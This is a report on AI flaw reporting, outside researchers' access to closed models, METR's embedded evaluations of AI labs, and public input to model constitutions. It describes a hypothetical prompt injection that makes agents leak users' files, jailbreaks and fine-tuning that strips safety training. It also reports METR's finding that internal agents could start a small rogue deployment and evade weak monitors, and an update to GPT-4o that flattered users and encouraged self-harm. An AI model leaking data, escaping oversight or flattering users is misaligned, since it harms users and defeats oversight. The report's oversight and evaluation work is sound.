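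Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, an option that matters to anyone who fears losing an account. Nine offered a way to make a report public. Eight had a process for sharing reports or coordinating with other organisations, and three of those eight belonged to AI developers. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to their competitors, even when the competitors' models probably have the same flaw.

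The shortest of the 12 forms, on OpenAI's bounty page, had seven fields, and the longest, run by MITRE, a nonprofit that works on security for the US government, had 53. People who report flaws wanted short forms, while the staff who receive reports wanted detail. A developer may need to know which version of a model was involved, whether the tester used the website or an API, and which country the tester was in, but most forms collected only the model's name. Recipients also said that they deal with a report more urgently if the flaw is already public, but only the forms from Google and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University recorded whether it was.

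Some reports could get the reporter into legal trouble. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, keeping or sending the evidence may be a crime, and no company's safe harbour can change that. Only one of the 12 forms, the AI Incident Database's, gave guidance on such cases.

### How FLARE-AI routes a report

Longpre and colleagues built a single form, also called FLARE-AI, whose output other organisations' systems can read. It accepts every kind of flaw, an approach the researchers took from their earlier work, including *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). A report goes through these stages:

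1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If the last answer is yes, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities.
2. The other two answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory, but a reporter can fill in as many as 30.
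3. The reporter selects the affected AI systems, and the form displays the company policies that the flaw may violate.
4. The software produces a structured file and suggests recipients, based on the systems and the kind of flaw.
5. The reporter can download the file and do nothing more, or choose from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The software then sends it to them by email or directly to their systems.

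The form is designed not to keep a central copy of reports, which would be an attractive target for thieves. It can also convert a report into the format each recipient uses, so that a security agency and a database of AI failures can both process it without retyping. CERT, MITRE and Hugging Face were among the organisations that helped set up this sharing.

The consultation led to several changes that protect reporters. Contact details, originally compulsory, became optional. The researchers also renamed the section on "policy violations" to "potential policy violations", because reporters seemed to be admitting wrongdoing under the old label. However, a company cannot ask an anonymous reporter how to reproduce the flaw.

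### A flaw in four companies' models

Suppose a tester finds a prompt injection that makes AI agents from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and a smaller company leak their users' files. Each company would need 20 days to fix it. The tester plans to publish the method 90 days after the first report.

With separate forms, the tester reports the flaw to OpenAI immediately, to Google five days later and to Anthropic five days after that. The tester never finds the smaller company's reporting address, so that company learns about the flaw from the publication. With shared routing, all four companies receive the report on the first day.

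| Company | Separate forms: learns of flaw | Separate forms: fixes it | Shared routing: learns of flaw | Shared routing: fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Day 0 | Day 20 | Day 0 | Day 20 |
| Google | Day 5 | Day 25 | Day 0 | Day 20 |
| Anthropic | Day 10 | Day 30 | Day 0 | Day 20 |
| Smaller company | Day 90 | Day 110 | Day 0 | Day 20 |

The four products are exposed for a total of 185 days with separate forms and 80 with shared routing. Of the 105 days saved, 90 come from the smaller company, whose users would also have spent 20 days exposed to an attack that anyone could look up. The main advantage of shared routing is therefore that it reaches companies the tester would otherwise have missed. It also saves some typing, since the three large companies' forms have 17 or 18 compulsory fields between them and FLARE-AI's has six.

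Sharing a report with more recipients also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient had a 2% chance of leaking the method before the flaw was fixed, the chance that at least one of four would leak it would be about 8% (1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.078). A tester with a very dangerous finding might do better to tell only the affected developers and one coordinating body at first, and submit it to public databases later.

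Shared routing also cannot make a company act. If the smaller company ignored the report, its users would still be exposed on day 90, and the tester would have to decide whether to publish anyway.

### Whether reports lead to fixes

Nobody seems to have measured how often reports of AI flaws lead to repairs. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers try early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had found before. The trial revealed confusing terms and missing options on the form, which the team then fixed, but it did not test whether companies would respond. Longpre and colleagues leave FLARE-AI's effect on reporting rates, sorting and coordination to future research.

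The evidence is better for ordinary software, where research cited by Longpre and colleagues shows that disclosure by outsiders has improved security and greatly sped up companies' repairs. But software flaws are usually easier to reproduce and fix than model behaviour, so AI companies may not respond in the same way.

Companies have responded differently in the few known AI cases. OpenAI quickly fixed the login flaw that Hacktron reported, and Anthropic eventually blocked Amazon's method against Fable 5. But the login flaw was in conventional software, and Anthropic was under pressure from the US government. In a less encouraging case described in Piao and colleagues' survey, a research team led by Boucher told several companies that their language models shared a flaw. The team received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time. Shared routing would make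 it easier to notify several companies, but this team had already done so.

Companies could provide much better evidence by publishing how many reports they confirm, how many they fix and how long the repairs take. Outsiders cannot easily work this out, because a developer can change a closed model without announcing it. Suppose a jailbreak used to work on 20% of attempts. If nothing had changed, it would still fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), so a tester who sees ten failures cannot be confident that the company has fixed it. It takes 14 failures to bring that chance below 5%. Without a technical safe harbour, a tester who sends the same forbidden request 14 times may lose their account before finishing the test.

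## Giving researchers more than ordinary use of a closed model

A tester with an ordinary account can send requests to a closed model and read its answers. That is enough to find a jailbreak, but it reveals little about why the jailbreak works or what the model could do after further training. Structured access lets selected outsiders investigate such questions.

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers. They found that the access researchers need beyond ordinary use varies greatly between fields. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that an outside auditor who sees only a model's answers can show that a fault exists, but can offer little evidence that a fault is absent.

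### The levels between a chat window and a download

The first step beyond a chat window is an API, which allows thousands of automated requests. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one, usually with some randomness, and some APIs also return these probabilities. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of beginning its reply to a forbidden request with a word that signals agreement. Someone who sees only the answers would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, while someone who sees the probabilities would find it on the first attempt. They would still have to check whether the rest of the answer was harmful.

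A developer can also give researchers versions without safeguards. A model that refuses every question about viruses will score zero on a virology test regardless of its ability, so researchers need a version that answers to measure that ability. Testers may also want to examine one safeguard at a time. Casper and colleagues point out that testers cannot distinguish a filter's effects from the underlying model's behavior by sending requests to the finished service. SecureBio could make that distinction with GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI gave SecureBio a version with the biology classifiers switched off.

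In fine-tuning through a service, a researcher uploads examples, the developer trains a separate copy of the model on them, and the researcher tests that copy. The simplest form teaches the model to imitate the examples. Some experiments require changing what the training rewards, or freezing one part of the model while the rest changes, and the developer must build the service to allow this.

Interpretability researchers, who study how a model works inside, need to read and often change its activations, the values it calculates while producing an answer. If setting one group of activations to zero stops the model from doing arithmetic, that group probably plays a part in arithmetic.

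Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot slants its answers to suit the user's politics. By sending requests, the auditor can compare the answers that self-described conservatives and liberals receive, but might never try the questions on which a slant appears. With access to the model's activations, its internal values, the auditor can train a small program called a probe to predict the user's politics from them. If the probe does no better than chance, the model probably does not represent the user's politics, which would rule out a slant on any question. This is good evidence but not proof, because a weak probe could miss information the model uses.

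None of this requires the researcher to hold the weights. The developer can run the researcher's code on its own computers and return only the results. In one proposal, researchers develop their tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. The developer still has to check what the results reveal. According to Casper and colleagues, a small sample of the weights is unlikely to help a thief much, but certain combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the model.

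Researchers can also work on the developer's premises, where they can study the model, read internal documents and question staff. The paper compares this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

The last step before open release is a gated download, which gives approved researchers the weights themselves and lets them do nearly everything that open release allows. But the developer has to trust every recipient to keep the file private. Meta shared its first LLaMA model this way, and it leaked within a week.

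### Which research needs which level

| Research task | Least access that will usually do | What deeper access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Finding jailbreaks | Ordinary API use | Automated attacks guided by the model's internal calculations |
| Measuring capabilities | API use of a version that does not refuse | Fine-tuning, to bring out abilities that ordinary requests miss |
| Testing whether safeguards survive fine-tuning | Fine-tuning through a service | A free choice of training method |
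| Interpretability | Reading and changing activations | Copies of the model from different stages of training |
| Repeating a result years later | Continued access to the same version | A copy that nobody can withdraw |

People who look for jailbreaks in a live service lose the least by working through an API, because most attackers have no better access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least this kind of access, because it lets auditors see how the system really behaves and use the same test on models with different designs, with less risk of a leak. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since the minimum access for a useful audit may still be too little for a rigorous one. The weakness of API testing matters most when a developer wants to show that a model lacks some dangerous ability.

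In 2023, several of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought API use was enough for many tests of a model's behaviour, but others had given up whole projects for lack of further access. One wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour but could not begin because there was no practical way to fine-tune one.

Eight of the 12 also complained that developers disclosed too little about their models. One researcher attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human ratings, then learned after publication that the developer had not trained the model that way. In another case, researchers left out a comparison between two OpenAI models because they could not tell whether the models differed only in the training they wanted to study. Bucknall and Trager recommend giving researchers "model families", sets of models that differ in one known respect, such as size. Developers could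 prevent mistakes about how a model was trained even more easily, by stating how they trained each one.

No service fully solves the problem of repeating a result years later. Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers keep old versions available after releasing new ones, but a developer can still withdraw them, sometimes for good reasons. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. This protected users, but anyone who wanted to study the faulty version afterwards needed OpenAI's help. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month. If OpenAI found a similar fault in that model, it could not withdraw the downloaded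 copies, but researchers could keep studying them.

### What open weights have added to safety research

Bucknall and Trager counted which models the authors of their 66 papers had studied:

| Authors | Their own organisation's models | Closed models through an API | Open models | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company researchers | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| University researchers | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
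| Companies and universities together | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Independent researchers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 6 | 22 | 6 |

University researchers used open models twice as often as they used an API alone. The type of research mattered even more. None of the 44 papers on interpretability or on making models behave as intended relied on an API alone. API use was common only in papers about testing models (five of 15).

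The sample is small and weighted towards companies. Bucknall and Trager began with papers from five organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and then added papers that cited them. They collected the papers in April 2023, before Meta released Llama 2, so the figures cannot show what researchers use now. The count also doesn't prove that a study would have been impossible on a closed model. But two large fields had no API-only papers, which is hard to explain by researchers' preferences because both fields depend on fine-tuning or activations.

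Some findings from open models have carried over to closed ones. For example, researchers used open weights to calculate attacks that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude. Casper and colleagues note that such attacks often look like gibberish, so a person writing requests by hand would be very unlikely to find them. But the handwritten attacks on Qwen in Gray Swan's contest did not carry over to Claude Opus 4.5.

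Research on fine-tuning has carried over better from open models to closed ones. Studies found that training a model on a few harmful examples can undo almost all of its safety training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note that several of these studies showed this through fine-tuning APIs. A developer that sells fine-tuning therefore has reason to take results from open models seriously.

Other discoveries depend on openness about data. By searching public training datasets, researchers found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse content, that earlier checks had missed. They could not have done this with only a model's weights. Researchers have also trained models on data with dangerous biology filtered out, and those models knew much less about it. One group's filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. A similar attempt with gpt-oss did not work,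 so whether filtering works seems to depend on how it is done. Outsiders cannot easily tell which result applies to closed models, because developers often do not publish how much data they filtered.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues also credit the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the most advanced ones. Outsiders could choose their own questions without a developer's approval, which is probably the clearest benefit of open weights for research. These examples do not show how much the research improved safety, and people who wanted to remove the safeguards had access to the same weights.

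### Whether a slightly older open model will do

In 2023, a closed developer had a weak case for telling outside researchers to use open models instead. Seven of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees pointed out that some abilities appear only in the largest models. One described telling a model that *x* and *y* stand for certain words and then continuing the conversation with those letters. GPT-4 did this easily, but the open models that researchers could study sometimes struggled. Researchers would learn little by looking inside a model for the mechanism behind something it could barely do.

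Open models are a much better alternative for researchers now that the best one is only about three months behind the public closed models. A researcher planning a year-long study of a general ability can expect an open model to have that ability before the study is half finished. Cost remains an obstacle because large models need expensive hardware, and one interviewee had ruled out open models for this reason.

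Three kinds of research still need the closed model: tests of a particular product's safeguards; urgent studies of a new danger, for which even three months is a long wait; and research that uses AI to do the work. *Model access for third-parties* warns that employees may have increasingly better models than outside safety researchers and auditors, and argues for closing this gap so that outsiders can use large amounts of AI labour for safety work. An older open model may be a good object of study but a poor research assistant compared with the models the developer's staff use.

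### What developers offer in 2026

The most widely available help is financial. OpenAI was offering researchers subsidised use of its API in 2023, though one doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that running enough requests for statistically reliable results could still cost too much. Credits let researchers run more requests, but they do not give access to the model's activations or to a version without safeguards.

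A second group gets less restricted models, as members of Project Glasswing did with Claude Mythos 5. That project was for cyber defence, so a researcher who wanted to study the model's biases would not have been an obvious candidate.

Outside evaluators get the most access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the Berkeley nonprofit METR, SecureBio, and the consulting firm Accenture. In October, Anthropic was also in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The six-member team had company hardware, desks, and nearly the same use of internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

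Some outside auditors now get much more access to leading closed models than they did in January 2024, when Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of such a model that had gone beyond ordinary requests and limited documentation. For *METR's Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning the models write before answering. The companies also gave METR private information about how they used and monitored AI.

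METR used this access to investigate whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust against efforts to stop it. Outsiders could use published weights to study what such agents can do, but not to learn how well a company monitors its own agents. In a separate three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found weaknesses in the system that monitored the company's agents. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

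### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its deepest published assessment, METR studied the speed of Anthropic's research. If AI helps a company build better AI, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than outsiders expect, and most of the evidence is inside the company. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff working at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined test scores, computing use, staff numbers and records of how employees used AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free AI use for the analysis.

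METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on its main measure, an index that combines many tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, but considered this very uncertain.

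The access let METR correct the impression that Anthropic's public statements gave. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In *METR's Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

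Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment. In *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included intermediate measurements, estimates of how much Anthropic's methods had improved, and details of forecasts. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could speed up other AI developers.

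That reason is plausible, since a competitor could learn a lot from knowing which methods worked. But METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can check only the published index and not most of METR's reasoning from the evidence to its conclusions.

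Anthropic also controlled what METR could examine. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Anthropic could also turn down individual requests, although METR received more than it had expected. METR saw test scores for unreleased models but, according to Brinsa, neither asked to try the models nor was given the chance in this assessment.

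METR's other 2026 engagements show how much the terms can vary:

| Work | What METR used | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Internal models with full reasoning, and private information from four companies | Withdraw from the exercise silently; remove private information |
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Ten business days of API access with visible reasoning; scores on 212 tests; a questionnaire and an interview | Review and edit the summary |
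| Review of Anthropic's misalignment risk, October | The company's internal risk report alone | Block publication or remove any part |
| Research speed at Anthropic, November | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | Remove non-public information |

A company's formal rights over an outside review do not always predict how it will use them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have blocked their October review but removed nothing. In November it had narrower rights but used them heavily, perhaps because METR had seen much more that was worth hiding. METR (2026) states that Anthropic could edit its summary of the Mythos 5.1 test and that METR approved the final text. Readers need this kind of note to interpret an outside evaluation.

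### Who chooses the examiner

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Gyges also considers METR too small for the task and objects that Anthropic can revoke its access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

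METR's record is better than this criticism suggests. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had drawn too much from a weak staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR more access over the following months. METR also disclosed that one member of its November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

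But METR itself says in the Frontier Risk Report that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Each choice can be justified on its own, but together they make it likely that a company will look somewhat better in such a report than in one by an examiner it could not exclude.

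The right to withdraw silently could do more damage. Suppose five evaluators each have an independent 20% chance of missing a serious problem. If a company had to publish one evaluation chosen at random, that evaluation would miss the problem 20% of the time. If the company could commission all five and publish only a favourable one, it could publish a reassuring result about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). There is no evidence that any company has done this. A public register that listed each evaluation before it started would let readers see if one did.

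An independent body could go further and decide who gets access. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, an early proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests that developers could let a neutral third party decide which uses of a model to permit, and that governments could require widely used models to be open to outside study. Under Longpre and colleagues' safe harbour proposal, independent reviewers would also consider researchers' requests. Such a body could assign examiners, set the level of access each study needs, and settle disputes. Casper and colleagues see a need for a way to rule on a developer's objection that an auditor's request is too dangerous. They also point to American financial auditing, where auditors must register with an oversight board, follow common standards and avoid conflicts of interest.

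The body would need technical staff, whom AI companies also want to hire, and the legal power to stop a company from refusing. It would also have to protect what the examiners learn. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI*, a report by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) for the British think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns not prevent evaluations that are critical to safety. Casper and colleagues write that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to carry secrets to a rival, because rivals regularly try to recruit them.

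Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that financial auditors check a company's accounts against settled rules, but nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Making examiners independent would not solve this problem. Cotra therefore thinks the field needs public evidence that many researchers can argue over before it can agree on standards for auditors. If so, the power to rule on redactions may matter more than the power to appoint examiners. An independent body could make a company explain how each item it wants to remove would help a competitor, and show the items it does remove to a second team.

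## Collecting public input on how a closed model should behave

People disagree about how a chatbot should behave, such as whether it should write erotic stories for adults or take sides on a political question. People who have a model's weights can settle such questions for themselves, but users of a closed model get the rules its developer chose. Several developers have therefore asked members of the public what those rules should be.

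The best documented attempt is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic carried out in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues describe training a language model on rules that about a thousand Americans had proposed and voted on, which they believe nobody had done before. Also in 2023, OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. It later reported a study of its own in *Collective alignment* (2025). Meta has held large discussion events that it calls community forums, and in September 2026 Microsoft asked the public to comment on a draft code for its models.

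A full exercise has eight steps:

1. Choose whom to ask.
2. Tell them what they need to know.
3. Gather statements about how the model should behave, or show people example answers.
4. Have them vote on the statements or rank the answers.
5. Find what different groups agree on.
6. Turn the result into rules.
7. Train a model on the rules, or amend the company's existing ones.
8. Test whether the model's behaviour has changed.

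Anthropic's experiment included all of these steps. Organisers' choices at each step can change the result, and Huang and colleagues describe most of the choices they made.

### Whom to ask and what to tell them

| Exercise | Participants | Where they lived | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 | United States | Voted on short rules and could propose their own |
| Meta, October 2023 | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | Answered surveys before and after discussion |
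| Meta, October 2024 | 887 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | Answered surveys before and after discussion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 | 19 countries | Ranked example answers |

For the Anthropic experiment, a survey company recruited people to match the US adult population in age, gender, income and region, but not race, which its tools did not track. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced too much unusable material.

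Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not distort the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But 42% had not, and the filter required more than having heard of it. The sample is therefore best seen as representing Americans who followed AI news. People who don't follow AI news still have to deal with AI, for instance when their bank replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot.

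Meta chose to inform its participants instead of filtering out those who knew little. Its forums use deliberative polling, in which people answer a survey, hear from experts, discuss the subject in small groups and then answer the survey again. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) covers the 2023 forum, which asked what principles should guide how a chatbot deals with users. In 2024 the questions were about AI agents, including how they should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", according to the lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. *Community forums* lists the number of participants and the countries for that year.

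Deliberation costs more than a survey, and whoever picks the experts can influence the result. *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI* reports that 49.8% of the 393 American participants thought AI had a positive impact before the 2023 forum, and that more than half of participants did afterwards. People may change their minds for good reasons when they learn more, so this shift does not show that the material was slanted. But Meta sells AI products, so it was right to bring in outside partners. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) names them as the Stanford lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company. A developer that wants others to trust such a result should also publish everything it showed participants.

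OpenAI included more countries but asked fewer people in each. About a third of its participants lived in the United States, which leaves an average of roughly 37 in each of the other 18 countries. If 37 people were a random sample of a country, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Meta's 2023 forum had nearly 400 people per country, for a margin of about five points. OpenAI's study can therefore show broad patterns, but not what Kenyans or Chileans want. Participants also had to read English, although they could explain their choices in their own language.

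### Collecting the statements

Anthropic's experiment used Polis, an online tool for finding agreement in large groups. It shows people one statement at a time, and they vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure". They can also add statements for others to vote on. The organisers required 30 votes before anyone could add one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense.

Huang and colleagues supplied 21 statements of their own to show participants what a useful one looked like. In pilots without examples, people were often confused and proposed statements unrelated to a chatbot's behaviour. Seven of the examples came from Anthropic's existing rules. Others were deliberately contentious, such as one that put the common good above individual preferences and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. They doubt that the examples affected the outcome, because participants supplied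 so many more statements. Still, people who see "The AI should not be threatening or aggressive" may write similar general rules instead of describing a particular situation they care about.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34, which does not match its totals.) Moderators reduced the list to 275 by removing statements that were duplicates, hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand. Where they could, they rewrote statements instead of deleting them, changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users."

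Some of the deletions were debatable. The moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot had no means of reporting anything. An AI agent with access to email could do it today, and people disagree about whether it should. Deleting a suggestion as impractical may therefore remove an opinion about what people want AI to do. Organisers could keep such statements in the vote and label them as beyond the current model's abilities.

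### Finding agreement across groups

A simple count of votes favours the largest group. Suppose that 1,000 people fall into two groups with different opinions, one of 900 and one of 100. In the large group, 90% agree with statement X, but only 20% of the small group do. Statement Y has the support of 70% of each group. X gets 810 + 20 = 830 votes and Y gets 630 + 70 = 700, so X wins the overall count. Other ways of combining the votes favour Y:

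| Method | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all voters | 83% | 70% | X |
| Average of the two groups' rates | 55% | 70% | Y |
| Lower of the two groups' rates | 20% | 70% | Y |
| Groups' rates multiplied together | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | Y |

Anthropic's experiment multiplied the groups' agreement rates, a method that Polis calls group-aware consensus. The score is 1 if everyone in every group agrees, and 0 if nobody in one of the groups does. A statement that one group rejects scores low, but the method is less strict than ranking statements by their minimum rate. For example, a statement with 95% support in one group and 60% in the other scores 0.57, ahead of one with 74% in both (0.55), although the second has the higher minimum.

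Multiplying the rates gives each member of a small group more influence. In the example, ten people in the small group can change its rate by as much as 90 people in the large group can change theirs. This protects the small group from rules that would harm its members, but it also lets an organised campaign block a rule that nearly everyone else wants. The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 85% support in every group scores 0.72 with two groups but 0.44 with five, so organisers should decide how to divide people before they see the scores.

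In the experiment, software formed the groups by placing people who voted alike near each other on a two-dimensional map and then dividing the map into clusters. The two groups had 708 and 386 members, 92 more in total than the reported number of participants. Each person had voted on only about 14% of the statements, so their placement was based on limited evidence.

Groups based on votes may not match the groups that most need protection. Suppose a tenth of participants have a disability and all of them oppose a rule that everyone else supports. If the opponents are spread evenly across two opinion groups, the rule gets 90% in each and scores 0.81, which was high enough to pass in this experiment. Huang and colleagues chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups. As a result, nobody knows whether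 any of the rules had this problem.

The legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but objects that it is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly prevents this, because the larger opinion group could not impose a rule that the smaller one rejected. The objection still holds for minorities that the software does not detect. It also holds for any minority that wants a rule of its own, because a small group can block a statement but cannot get one adopted without wide support elsewhere.

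### Turning votes into a constitution

Constitutional AI, the training method Anthropic used, relies on a list of written principles called a constitution. A model writes two answers to a request, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones picked.

To decide how many of the 275 statements to include, the organisers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number. This kept the comparison between the two constitutions fair and reduced the risk that training would fail. But the level of agreement a public statement needed then depended on how many ideas Anthropic's document contained. The cut-off was 0.723, well above the score of Statement Y in the example above.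 A statement could reach it with about 85% support in both groups.

Many statements scored close to the cut-off, since the median score was 0.70. If the votes were spread evenly, each statement received about 139, of which about 49 came from the smaller group. With so few votes, chance could move a score near the cut-off by about 0.1 in either direction. A second sample of a thousand Americans would probably have produced a noticeably different list, even if public opinion had not changed.

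Three people then separately merged statements with the same meaning and settled their differences, so that an idea submitted by many people would not count several times. However, Anthropic's own constitution repeated ideas, using "harmless" six times, so the two documents treated emphasis differently. The public constitution also gave every principle equal weight, whether it had barely passed or had nearly everyone's support.

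Rewording the statements for the AI judge could change their meaning. One of the organisers' examples, "The AI should not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty", became "Choose the response that least endorses torture, slavery, or cruelty." The original forbids any endorsement, but under the new version, if both answers being compared endorse cruelty, the judge has to pick the milder one. This results more from the training method than from a mistake by the organisers, but people who voted for a ban might not recognise the result.

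The principles can also conflict, because the model should choose the most helpful answer under one and the least dangerous answer under another. Participants judged each statement separately and did not rank them, so the organisers left the model to decide which principle takes priority. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such trade-offs need far more human input.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's rules put more emphasis on objectivity, balanced information and making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. More than half of them described what the model should do, whereas Anthropic's focused on what it should avoid. Participants mostly used their own words, while Anthropic had drawn on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Under one public principle, the model should resist jailbreaks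 in which people try to trick it into ignoring its rules by "claiming training mode".

### How the two models differed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, which they call the standard constitution. They kept everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random numbers used in training, so any difference between the models should come from the constitutions.

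| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harm, as rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The public's rules did not make the model less capable. The human ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 22-point difference means that raters preferred one model in about 53% of comparisons. It is unclear which model they preferred on harm, because the score appears as "harmlessness" in the paper's text and "harmfulness" in its table. Either way, the difference was small and only just statistically significant.

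BBQ tests for bias with questions that the given text cannot settle, such as which of two people did something wrong, and checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The model trained on the public's rules did so less often in every category. Its advantage was particularly large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. The emphasis on objectivity may also have helped, since a model that sticks to the facts will more often reply that it cannot tell. But Huang and colleagues trained each model only once. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much of the gap was due to chance.

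Another test compared the models' answers to opinion surveys with those of Americans across the political spectrum. Neither model was further left or right than the other. The model trained on the public's rules resembled every political group two to three percentage points less than the other model did, apparently because it more often declined to give an opinion. This is compatible with what participants had asked for, since an impartial assistant need not share their views.

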